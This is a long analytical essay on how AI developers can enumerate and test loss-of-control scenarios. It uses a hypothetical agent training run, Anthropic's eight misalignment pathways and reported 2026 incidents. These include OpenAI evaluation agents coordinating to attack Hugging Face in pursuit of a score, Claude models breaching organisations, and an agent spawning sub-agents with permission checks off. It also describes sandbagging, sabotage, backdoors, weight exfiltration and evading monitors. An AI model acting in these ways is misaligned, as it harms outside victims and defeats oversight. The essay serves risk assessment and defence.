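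Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the more basic objection that an AI that has taken control will probably keep it, and can then take as long as it likes to cause extinction. It could, for example, order one part of the population to kill the rest. If so, RAND's requirement that an AI hide its actions applies only while people are still in charge, and the decisive event is the earlier loss of control.

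Outcome-led analysis also works for less severe losses. One loss to avoid in the example run is a copy of the model running where the developer cannot stop it. To cause this, agents would need access to the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. They would also need a way to send the file out, computers elsewhere powerful enough to run the model, and a way to keep it running there unnoticed. If the file is 2 terabytes and the developer caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, copying it takes about 44 hours. The scenario therefore requires nearly two days in which nobody notices the transfer or nobody acts to stop it. The boundary list included the model but not the weights file or the traffic cap, and both belong on it.

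### Writing the future month by month

*AI 2027* is a long story, with forecasts attached, that begins in 2025 and works forwards. *About Us*, a page by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, credits the content to four of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the livelier prose to the writer Scott Alexander. Lifland says in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they wrote it because plenty of people had claimed that AI might take over but had not worked out what that would look like from start to finish.

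In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating its programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. Staff then notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind. In one ending, the company doesn't slow down, and the AIs build successors that share their own goals. By 2030 they control almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI, and the new method happens to work.

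In the racing ending, the warning reaches the right people, but they vote to carry on because of what they would lose by stopping. No fault tree for a training run would contain that vote.

AI 2027 drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed its text. Dean's forecasts of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. For the AI's goals, the authors wrote out a range of hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Lifland recalls that they gave it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Their forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how quickly it would improve afterwards, came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. These forecasts therefore mainly explain the story and shaped it only a little.

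Lifland also points out a trap for anyone who writes this way. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the likeliest development will never include one. Yet over three years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%.

A story made up entirely of likely steps has too few surprises to be likely as a whole. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred in that direction. The team also tried for some time to write a happy ending with a longer slowdown, which would have left more room for error, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. They regard that as a useful finding, though it may reflect a few people's limited imagination as much as real constraints on diplomacy.

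### Marking the story against events

Because the story contains dates and numbers, forecasters can check it against events. If events are roughly following the plot, they estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story and adjust their forecasts to match. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the story's pace, so a year of plot takes about 18 months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the story had a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Later in 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures, with about 75% as a working figure.

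The rise is hard to interpret because the authors had meanwhile dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. The averaging method also matters. If they had averaged the 2025 predictions individually instead of by category, the first estimate would already have been 75%. They preferred the category average of 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

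The errors are more instructive than the averages because they all concern institutions, which are the main reason to write a story. The authors judge the early-2026 chapter, on automated coding, to be very accurate. But in the next chapter the Chinese government consolidates its country's AI projects, which they think has not happened. The story also has OpenBrain secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, a standard they doubt Anthropic and OpenAI have reached. Their biggest numerical error was on how much attention the public pays to AI. They have not yet graded the loss of control, which the story places in 2027 and after. A developer can reasonably use the committee's vote as a situation to prepare for, but the record so far is no evidence of how such a vote would go.

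### Putting people in the room

The writer of a story makes every character's decisions, whereas a tabletop exercise gives those decisions to other people, who have little time and incomplete information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports four runs of RAND's loss-of-control exercise, Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group of 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior committee of the US National Security Council and advising the President.

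The organisers introduced events in two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

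Players' decisions depended largely on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a move on Taiwan. If AI agents were loose, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. These responses were hard to combine, but some measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they doubted that the government could. In the second turn, all four wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

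One group of players noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that the whole response relied on. They identified this common-cause failure without drawing a diagram.

The exercise has limits as a source of scenarios. It begins after people have lost control, so it doesn't show how the agents got out or which barriers failed. The organisers made the agents silent and widespread, so the players' sense of helplessness is unsurprising. In one group, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, and real officials might decide differently. But players had difficulty with attribution in every run, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the situation rather than one group's temperament. A developer's scenario should allow for the possibility that outsiders will spend days blaming somebody else.

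According to Girven, RAND staff ran 52 such exercises on nine different AI crises in about a year. Some concern misuse rather than loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about viruses that people create with AI. AI Futures Project has run its own four-hour exercise more than 30 times. The story starts in April 2027, which the designers consider the last point they can predict with any confidence. Cyberattacks happen every time, an invasion of Taiwan sometimes, and a world war in a few cases. These counts are not probabilities, because they reflect what players do from the starting position that the designers gave them.

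A developer could run a much smaller exercise with the on-call engineer, the head of training, a security specialist and a lawyer. In the scenario, at two in the morning on day 9 of the example run, the monitor reports a connection from the scoring service to an unknown address. An hour later in game time, a hosting firm abroad emails to complain about strange programs on its machines. The organiser notes who reads the email, how long they take to connect it with the alert, and whether anyone has the authority to ask the firm to switch its machines off.

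### Asking a panel of experts

In a meeting, senior people tend to set the direction. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart. A coordinator asks each expert privately for scenarios, merges the answers into one list, and sends it back with the reasons but without the names. The experts add, correct or split entries, and the coordinator repeats the process until the list stops changing much.

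Delphi panels often aim for agreement, which is a poor goal when collecting scenarios because only one panelist may have thought of the worst credible one. The coordinator should therefore delete an entry only if it duplicates another, meaning that the same barriers fail and the same harm follows. Anonymity also does not make experts independent, and if all of them have read *AI 2027*, many will submit versions of it.

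The Centre for Future Generations used expert groups, roughly on the Delphi model, to develop scenarios about advanced AI, but it does not present its approach as a replicable method, so its work is weak evidence for Delphi itself. The centre also used morphological analysis, in which analysts list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, and go through the combinations. The example run has three uncertainties with three values each. The agents might get out through the sandbox, the scoring service or a password left in a task's files. The monitor, an outside firm or nobody might notice. After the halt, nothing, some programs or a copy of the model might remain. Many of the 27 combinations are nearly identical or make little sense, and a panel can discard them quickly, but nine begin with the stray password, a route that the fault tree left out.

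AI Futures Project offers $2,500 to anyone who writes a high-quality alternative scenario, which is a simpler way to find what its authors missed.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely, because two things cannot happen together more often than either one happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s how readily people judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

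Professional forecasters made the same mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though a suspension could have come about in many other ways. The invasion made a suspension seem more likely by providing a reason for it.

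Long stories suffer badly from the arithmetic. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

With 20 such steps, the probability falls to about 1%. Lifland accepts this trade-off in the AXRP interview. He says the authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions and filled in many details that they knew to be unlikely. Readers may not distinguish those details from the main forecasts. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade the reader.

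A scenario can test a plan even if nobody has assigned it a probability, just as a company can benefit from a fire drill without predicting where or when a fire will start. Smith and colleagues argue similarly that the effects of very advanced AI are so uncertain that governments will probably make policy in response to crises, so it is worth preparing for a few. If a developer learns from an exercise that nobody on its staff can reach the hosting firm, that is worth knowing however improbable the scenario. But the developer also needs some idea of likelihood to decide whether to fix that problem before the perimeter, or whether to start the run at all.

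It helps to attach the probability to a family of events rather than to a single story. Suppose that agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on outside systems through the scoring service at some point in the example run. In the story, this happens on day 9, at night, to a hosting firm. If those details have chances of 1 in 14, 1 in 3 and 1 in 5, the story's own probability is about 1 in 210,000. A developer who reported that figure instead of the 1 in 1,000 that matters for the decision would understate the danger by a factor of 210, while someone gripped by the story might overstate it by as much.

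### Turning a story into a scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks the same questions about each of its scenarios, including what preconditions would make it viable, what its main difficulties are and what a successful end state would be. Its scenarios describe how governments might manage AI, but a story about a training run needs a similar set of questions.

In one scenario, someone opens the scoring service's internet connection so that a grading script can download a package. Agents submit code that installs itself on a hosting firm's machines. The monitor raises an alert, but the engineer assumes it is false. The next day, managers argue over whether to halt the run, because a rival has just released a new model. When they finally halt it, the programs keep running at the hosting firm, and the firm's customers lose service for two days.

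| Entry | Rule | In this story |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Name a state that staff can check today | The scoring service has an open internet connection |
| Barriers that fail | List them in order, with a reason for each, and include people | The engineer dismisses the alert; managers delay the halt; the halt does not reach outside machines |
| Required capabilities | State what the agents must be able to do, in a form that someone can test | Write code that installs itself on other firms' machines and works there without the model |
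| End state | Give the harm, the victims, and whether people have regained control | One firm's customers lose service for two days; the developer cannot stop the programs |
| Observable signs | Name something that a particular person would see, preferably before the harm | Outgoing traffic from the scoring service; a complaint from the hosting firm |

Filling in the capabilities exposes a gap in the plot. The halt stops the model along with the run, leaving only an ordinary program at the hosting firm that can no longer query the model for instructions. Either such a program could cause two days of disruption by itself, or the agents have copied the model's weights, which takes 44 hours at the capped rate and so needs a longer delay than the one in the story. These are separate scenarios with different harms, and the analyst should write down both.

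The rival's new model matters only because it gives managers a reason to delay, so it does not get its own entry. The developer can weaken that reason in advance by letting the engineer halt the run without asking anyone.

Signs need numbers and dates, because otherwise nothing that happens can count against the story. *AI 2027* gave a figure of 85% and a date of mid-2025 for one of its predictions, which made it possible to tell that the prediction was running late. The sign "staff start to ignore the monitor" is too vague to be proved wrong, but it could be rewritten as "staff close more than five alerts a day without opening the transcript", which the developer can begin counting on day 1.

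## Testing whether a list of scenarios is complete

Each method applied to the example run revealed something the others missed. The fault tree drew attention to the scoring service, STPA to the engineer who disbelieves an alert, and a grid of combinations to the password left in a task's files. This suggests that another method would reveal something new. Analysts have no master list to check against, but they can instead examine how people drew up the list and see whether real events keep falling outside it.

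Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a list that allows both. Each entry is a "pathway", a type of scenario in which a model's misaligned actions could contribute to a catastrophe.

### The eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in February, has eight:

1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. The model does slightly poor work on many safety projects, and no single piece is bad enough to attract attention. Safety methods then fall behind the models that need them.
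2. Targeted sabotage of safety research. The model spoils one important project, for example by altering the results of a test. The company might later release a dangerous model because of the false result.
3. Code backdoors. The model writes a hidden weakness into the company's software. It gains nothing at the time, but a more capable successor could use the weakness to get past a control.
4. Poisoned training data. The model plants examples in the data for future models, so that they pick up a harmful tendency that nobody chose.
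5. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation. The model copies its own weights out of the company and keeps running on computers where its developer cannot stop it.
6. Persistent rogue internal deployment. A copy of the model runs inside the company, using the company's own computers, without the usual monitoring. Defences at the perimeter do not help, because nothing crosses it.
7. Sabotage of research at other AI developers. Rival companies use Claude too, and some may watch it less closely than Anthropic does.
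8. Sabotage of decisions in major governments. Officials who rely on the model receive slanted analysis, and make worse decisions about AI or about other dangers.

Most of these pathways would do little visible harm immediately. Anthropic gives priority to actions that could greatly raise the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. A pathway that raised the chance of such a catastrophe from 2% to 3% would qualify.

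A pathway is also much broader than a scenario. In the example run, the fifth pathway covers the theft of the weights file, and the fourth is close to the case where the next model learns a trick from this run's transcripts. But the attack on the hosting firm doesn't clearly fit any pathway if no copy of the model leaves the developer.

### Nine, eight, six and eight again

The list began in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) finalised in October 2025. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and produced nine "representative" pathways. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released it together with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The list has changed with each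 report since:

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Includes leaks that sabotage the developer |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | The leaks are gone |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Other developers and governments are gone |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | 8 | Other developers and governments return |

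In the missing ninth pathway, a model deliberately harms its developer by leaking proprietary information. None of the other titles obviously covers this, since self-exfiltration is about a model getting itself out, not giving away secrets. In the pilot, Anthropic called leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out and the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. That distance from harm may explain the deletion, but it is a better reason to rank leaks low on a list of catastrophes than to remove them. Anthropic also wrote in the pilot that its evidence was weaker against one-off actions than against long, careful plans, and a leak needs only one action. If an agent in the example run posted the monitor's code on a public website, the leak would not hurt anyone that day, but it would make every later scenario that depends on fooling the monitor more likely.

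The cut from eight to six has a clearer explanation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does not consider risks from outside use because Mythos Preview had no general release, which the company reasoned made those risks much smaller. That was reasonable for a model with few customers, though even one customer can matter a great deal if it writes widely used software.

The February threat model included cases where models "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By April, Anthropic had excluded "honest mistakes", but kept harm that a model causes as a side effect of a misaligned action. The titles of the six remaining scenarios barely changed, but the scenarios now covered less. Anthropic described the six as "sufficiently representative of the risks we intend this report to cover", which is weak evidence that the list is complete, because Anthropic also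 chose which risks to cover.

### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

Anthropic's August report includes an explicit claim of completeness, Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic needs this claim because it adds up the risk through the eight pathways, the risk through anything else, and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. A strong case against all eight pathways limits only the first risk, so without Claim 7 the second could be any size.

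The argument is mainly that Anthropic has thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe. The eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find, and it has a case against each one. An obvious objection is that the list is limited to what Anthropic could think of.

The objection is fair but incomplete, because a careful search that finds nothing is some evidence that nothing is there. How much depends on how good the search is. Suppose that, before looking, an analyst puts the chance of a serious missing pathway at 50%. If a search would find such a pathway nine times in ten and finds none, the chance falls to

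0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. Claim 7 therefore needs an estimate of how often searches like Anthropic's succeed, and the company's own record of being surprised is probably the only source for one.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He calls Anthropic's eight pathways "not a bad list of plausible things to go wrong", but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. He says this would follow only if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning examples that developers keep out of a model's training so that its score on them shows how it will do on new cases. Anthropic listed the eight pathways and then prepared for them, so success against them shows how well it prepared but is much weaker evidence about a pathway nobody prepared for.

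Anthropic's best reply would be that its defences are general. Claim 1 in the same report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, a monitor that catches careful sabotage should also catch clumsy misbehaviour of a kind nobody listed. This is a good argument, but it depends on somebody looking at the evidence, and the list affects where Anthropic looks. According to Mowshowitz, its monitors search for deception, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, and then for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. The first four categories are broad, but the last is defined by the list, so a gap in the list weakens both the analysis and the monitoring.

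### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees*, published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports experiments on how well people notice that a list is incomplete. The experiments used a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 failures and divided them among the branches.

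Other participants saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The answers of the people who saw the full tree show how large that category ought to have become:

| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
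| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

In the second row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but the catch-all category grew by only about 6, roughly a sixth of what was missing. In the third row, it grew by a little over a quarter of what was missing. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the category.

In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan questioned this interpretation, arguing that participants may have read the remaining branches broadly enough to include the missing causes. Without a battery branch, for example, someone could reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. If so, participants overlooked fewer causes than the figures imply. Developers would still have a problem, because a cause filed under the wrong branch will probably get the wrong barrier.

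The same thing could easily happen with the example run. If its fault tree left out the scoring service, the remaining sandbox, perimeter and monitor would still look like a thorough design. On the figures used earlier, agents have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on outside systems through the sandbox wall and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so through the scoring service, so the shorter tree would omit about nine-tenths of the risk.

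Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two. Four of Anthropic's eight pathways concern damage to research, code or data inside the developer. A reader could easily conclude that half the danger is there, but the number of pathways reflects only how finely Anthropic divided that part of the subject.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The incidents of 2026 come closer to a held-out test, since nobody at Anthropic chose them to fit the list. In the largest, from 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out,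 and moved to contain them.

METR investigated separately and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

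This was a loss of control by the test of whether people can promptly stop the agents, because no one can halt an attack that they have not connected with their own computers. It is harder to place among the eight pathways. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation is the closest, but that pathway centers on a model copying itself out of the company, and agents can break into another firm without doing that. The message board partly resembles a rogue internal deployment, except that OpenAI had started these agents itself. Hugging Face is part of the AI industry, but the apparent motive has nothing to do with undermining another company's research.

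Anthropic could fairly answer that the list is for catastrophes and that this was not one. But in Mowshowitz's reading, most of the harm in the events at OpenAI was incidental, and it included corruption of the training pipeline, which can damage safety research as badly as a deliberate plot. He finds several of the eight pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they require. On this view, the list has roughly the right outcomes but omits a common way of reaching them, in which agents do damage while pursuing a high score.

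The incident also exposes a weakness in how analysts separate scenarios. The analysis of the first example run treated fooling the scoring program and attacking outside firms as separate outcomes, but an analyst should connect them. If METR is right about the motive, a model's focus on the scoring program can lead it to attack an outside firm.

### Tests that were online by mistake

The incidents at OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own past evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic noticed none of this until that large review. This is a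 problem for the argument that Anthropic's models would leave evidence if they misbehaved, because the evidence existed, in some cases for months, before Anthropic noticed it.

Sources disagree about what the review's figure of 141,006 counts. Mowshowitz writes that the models had unintended internet access that many times. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar treats it as the number of runs that Anthropic reviewed, and asks which models and types of test it covers. Three breaches in 141,006 is about 1 in 47,000, and at that rate the example run's 10 million episodes would produce roughly 210 breaches. But if only some of the runs were online, or only some gave the model a reason to attack anything, the rate among those runs was higher. Casar's office also asks whether Anthropic can confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In September Reuters reported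 that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

The fifth pathway is again the closest match, and again it fits poorly, because the barrier between the test and the internet was missing from the start and no model had to defeat it. Anthropic's threat model has also excluded honest mistakes since April, and a model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise seems to have made one. This distinction does not change the effect on the 15 systems that ran the package.

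The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar in tests that deliberately gave models internet access. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several models with some or all of their normal safeguards removed. In ten runs (about 8%), models acted against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to plant malicious code in somebody else's open-source project. The 8% rate applies to one demanding task with safeguards reduced or removed, not to ordinary use.

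These events led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) confirms that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", and it left its list of eight pathways unchanged, so the events that worried it most had no entry of their own. Raising the rating was sensible, but the next step would have been to add the missing entry, which would have required someone to say which barriers failed and who should have noticed.

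The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. The eighth pathway describes a government that uses the model and receives bad advice from it, so it doesn't cover these agents, which approached from outside. An analyst who sorted incidents by victim would put this one under the eighth pathway because the target was a government, and would learn nothing about the barrier that failed.

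### Second teams

The most direct check on a list is to have other people write another one before they read it. If the two teams work independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose that one team finds 20 scenarios for the example run, a second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of everything there was to find, the total is

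15 / 0.6 = 25.

Together the teams have 23 different scenarios, so about two are missing. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but scenarios are not equally easy to think of, and every team will list the obvious ones and miss the strange ones. Two teams with the same training and reading will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

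Outsiders have already found gaps in this way. A METR staff member spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz came to see this as bad news, because it means the company was operating with worse ones. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, identifies a type of scenario that company risk reports had not explicitly discussed, except for Anthropic's report on Mythos. Misalignment could begin in one running copy of a model and spread to others during use, for example through shared memory. The message board in the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can acquire a shared channel without anybody planning it, although shared messages do not prove shared misalignment.

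Reviews of a finished report are less suited to finding missing scenarios. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses each major claim by whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. A review that works claim by claim can miss a scenario the report never mentions, because there is no claim about it to assess.

A developer can also test the reviewers by repeating the 1978 experiment on them. The developer deletes one branch from each of ten fault trees and counts how many the reviewers restore. If they restore three, their searches succeed about 30% of the time, and a search that finds nothing lowers the 50% chance of a serious missing pathway in the earlier calculation only to 41%. The test overstates how well the reviewers find missing pathways, because somebody had already thought of all ten deleted branches.

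### Room for what nobody listed

Both the pilot and the February report have a heading for "other pathways", which is better than having none, but people tend to leave such headings nearly empty. One remedy is to use past experience to set the share of total risk assigned to "other". If six of a developer's last ten surprises fitted no scenario on the list at the time, the developer should not assign "other" only 8% of the total risk, however thorough the rest of the list looks.

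The monitor also needs a catch-all. Mowshowitz proposes that it should flag anything it does not understand, even if nothing in the transcript looks dangerous, and that every output should have some chance of being checked, so that no kind of activity is always safe from inspection. Random checks alone would achieve little in the example run. Staff who read 20 random transcripts a day would read 280 in 14 days. If a strange new behaviour occurs in 1 episode in 10,000, the run will contain about 1,000 cases, but the staff will have only about a 3% chance of reading even one. If the monitor instead sends them the 20 transcripts it scores as oddest each day, their chances should be far better, provided that the behaviour scores as odd.

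### Near misses and the scenarios left out

Some gaps first show up as small accidents. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one on Anthropic's own computing cluster. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task with access to very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

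The result looked much like the sixth pathway, with powerful agents working inside the company and no one watching. An outdated instruction and an unmonitored account caused it, without any model scheming. A developer that treats this as an "accidental deletion" will fix only the deletion. It will get a new entry for the list if it instead asks which scenario the event would have become with a worse model or a worse task.

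A review of near misses can't count those that monitoring failed to record. Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic in which models use tools, so on average it would see 1 in 500 near misses there. The blog post also describes a setting that turned off some biological safeguards for eleven months and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so a count of near misses would have shown none. Before treating a low count as reassuring, an analyst should check whether the fault that causes a near miss could also keep it from being recorded.

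Developers should also publish the scenarios they rejected, with the reason for each rejection and the evidence that would justify restoring the scenario. For example, the entry for Anthropic's leak pathway might read, "Removed because the harm is indirect; restore if a model discloses confidential material in testing." Outsiders could then dispute the reason. Now, they have to compare two tables of contents to notice that a scenario was removed.

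SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, gives credit for published risk models and for documented reasons when a company excludes a risk. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%, and SaferAI rated every company's risk management weak or worse. The scores cover much more than scenario lists and predate all of the 2026 risk reports, so they are only indirect evidence about the current lists.

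Publishing a detailed list of rejected scenarios could reveal weaknesses that a developer would otherwise withhold. Anthropic, for example, withholds the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of the August report, partly to keep them out of the data that will train future models. A developer could instead publish the type of scenario and the reason for rejecting it, and show the details only to outside reviewers.

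The last check is a running record of surprises. For each one, the developer notes when it began, who noticed it and when, and which scenario on the list it matched at the time, if any. The Hugging Face entry would read: "began 11 July; disclosed by the victim on 16 July; traced by the developer on 20 July; no good match." The developer in the example run could also require that, after any surprise without a match, nobody starts another run until the list has a new entry and a named person has checked the barriers that entry depends on.

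## Deciding which scenarios are credible

Each check for completeness has made the list for the example run longer, and nobody can prepare for everything on it before a 14-day run begins, so the developer has to decide which scenarios are credible. A test for credibility that is too loose would keep everything from a mistyped network address to human extinction, leaving staff with no basis for choosing what to work on first. But the developer could also make the test so strict that it rules out a scenario that later happens.

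British planners were too strict about how large an outbreak they considered credible. Their 2017 National Risk Register included new infectious diseases other than influenza, but allowed for only about 100 deaths. Covid-19, a disease of this kind, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

An analyst can judge whether a scenario is credible by estimating how often it would happen, checking whether the system has everything the scenario requires, or looking for similar past events.

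### A cut-off by frequency

Regulators of physical systems often set a frequency below which they ignore a scenario. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Standard Review Plan, a new reactor must withstand an accident at a nearby airport, railway or chemical plant if the accident would cause a serious release of radiation more often than about once in 10 million years. Where data are poor, reviewers may leave out an accident calculated to cause such a release once in a million years, if there is good reason to think the true frequency is lower.

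For airliners on a route that passes over the reactor, the yearly chance of a hit is roughly

crashes per mile flown × flights per year × area of the plant / width of the route.

The Commission uses a rate of 4 crashes per 10 billion miles flown. With 200,000 flights a year, a plant of 0.02 square miles and a route 10 miles wide, the chance that a plane hits the plant is 1.6 in 10 million a year. If any hit would cause a serious release, the designers have to plan for one. With 20,000 flights a year, the chance is a tenth as large and they don't have to. Every number in the calculation comes from flight records, crash records or a map.

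Airliner designers work to a stricter figure. Under American and European guidance, a fault that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults, and divided the allowed rate equally among them. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

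The example run has 2,000 agents working for 336 hours, or 672,000 agent-hours. Accumulating a billion agent-hours would take almost 1,500 such runs, each with a different model.

The UK's National Risk Register uses a looser method that needs less data. For each risk, planners describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after setting aside highly unlikely variations. They then place its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks. The 2023 edition includes a pandemic with up to 840,000 deaths. The lowest band has no floor, so planners exclude scenarios earlier, when they decide which variations are too unlikely to describe, and that step went wrong in 2017. The 2023 edition treats AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and gives it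 no reasonable worst-case scenario.

Any frequency cut-off has to apply to a family of scenarios, because a developer could otherwise remove every entry from the list by adding detail until its frequency fell below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 per run, for example, the escape through the scoring service would stay on the list, but the detailed story of day 9, at 1 in 210,000, would be removed.

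### Checking what a scenario requires

An analyst without data on how often a scenario occurs can list the capabilities, dispositions and access the model would need to cause it. If one of these is clearly missing, the scenario is not credible for now. British planners assess terrorism in much the same way, by considering the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets.

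The fullest test of this kind so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write as they work, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the agents at work inside the four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whereas most risk reports cover one model at the time of its release.

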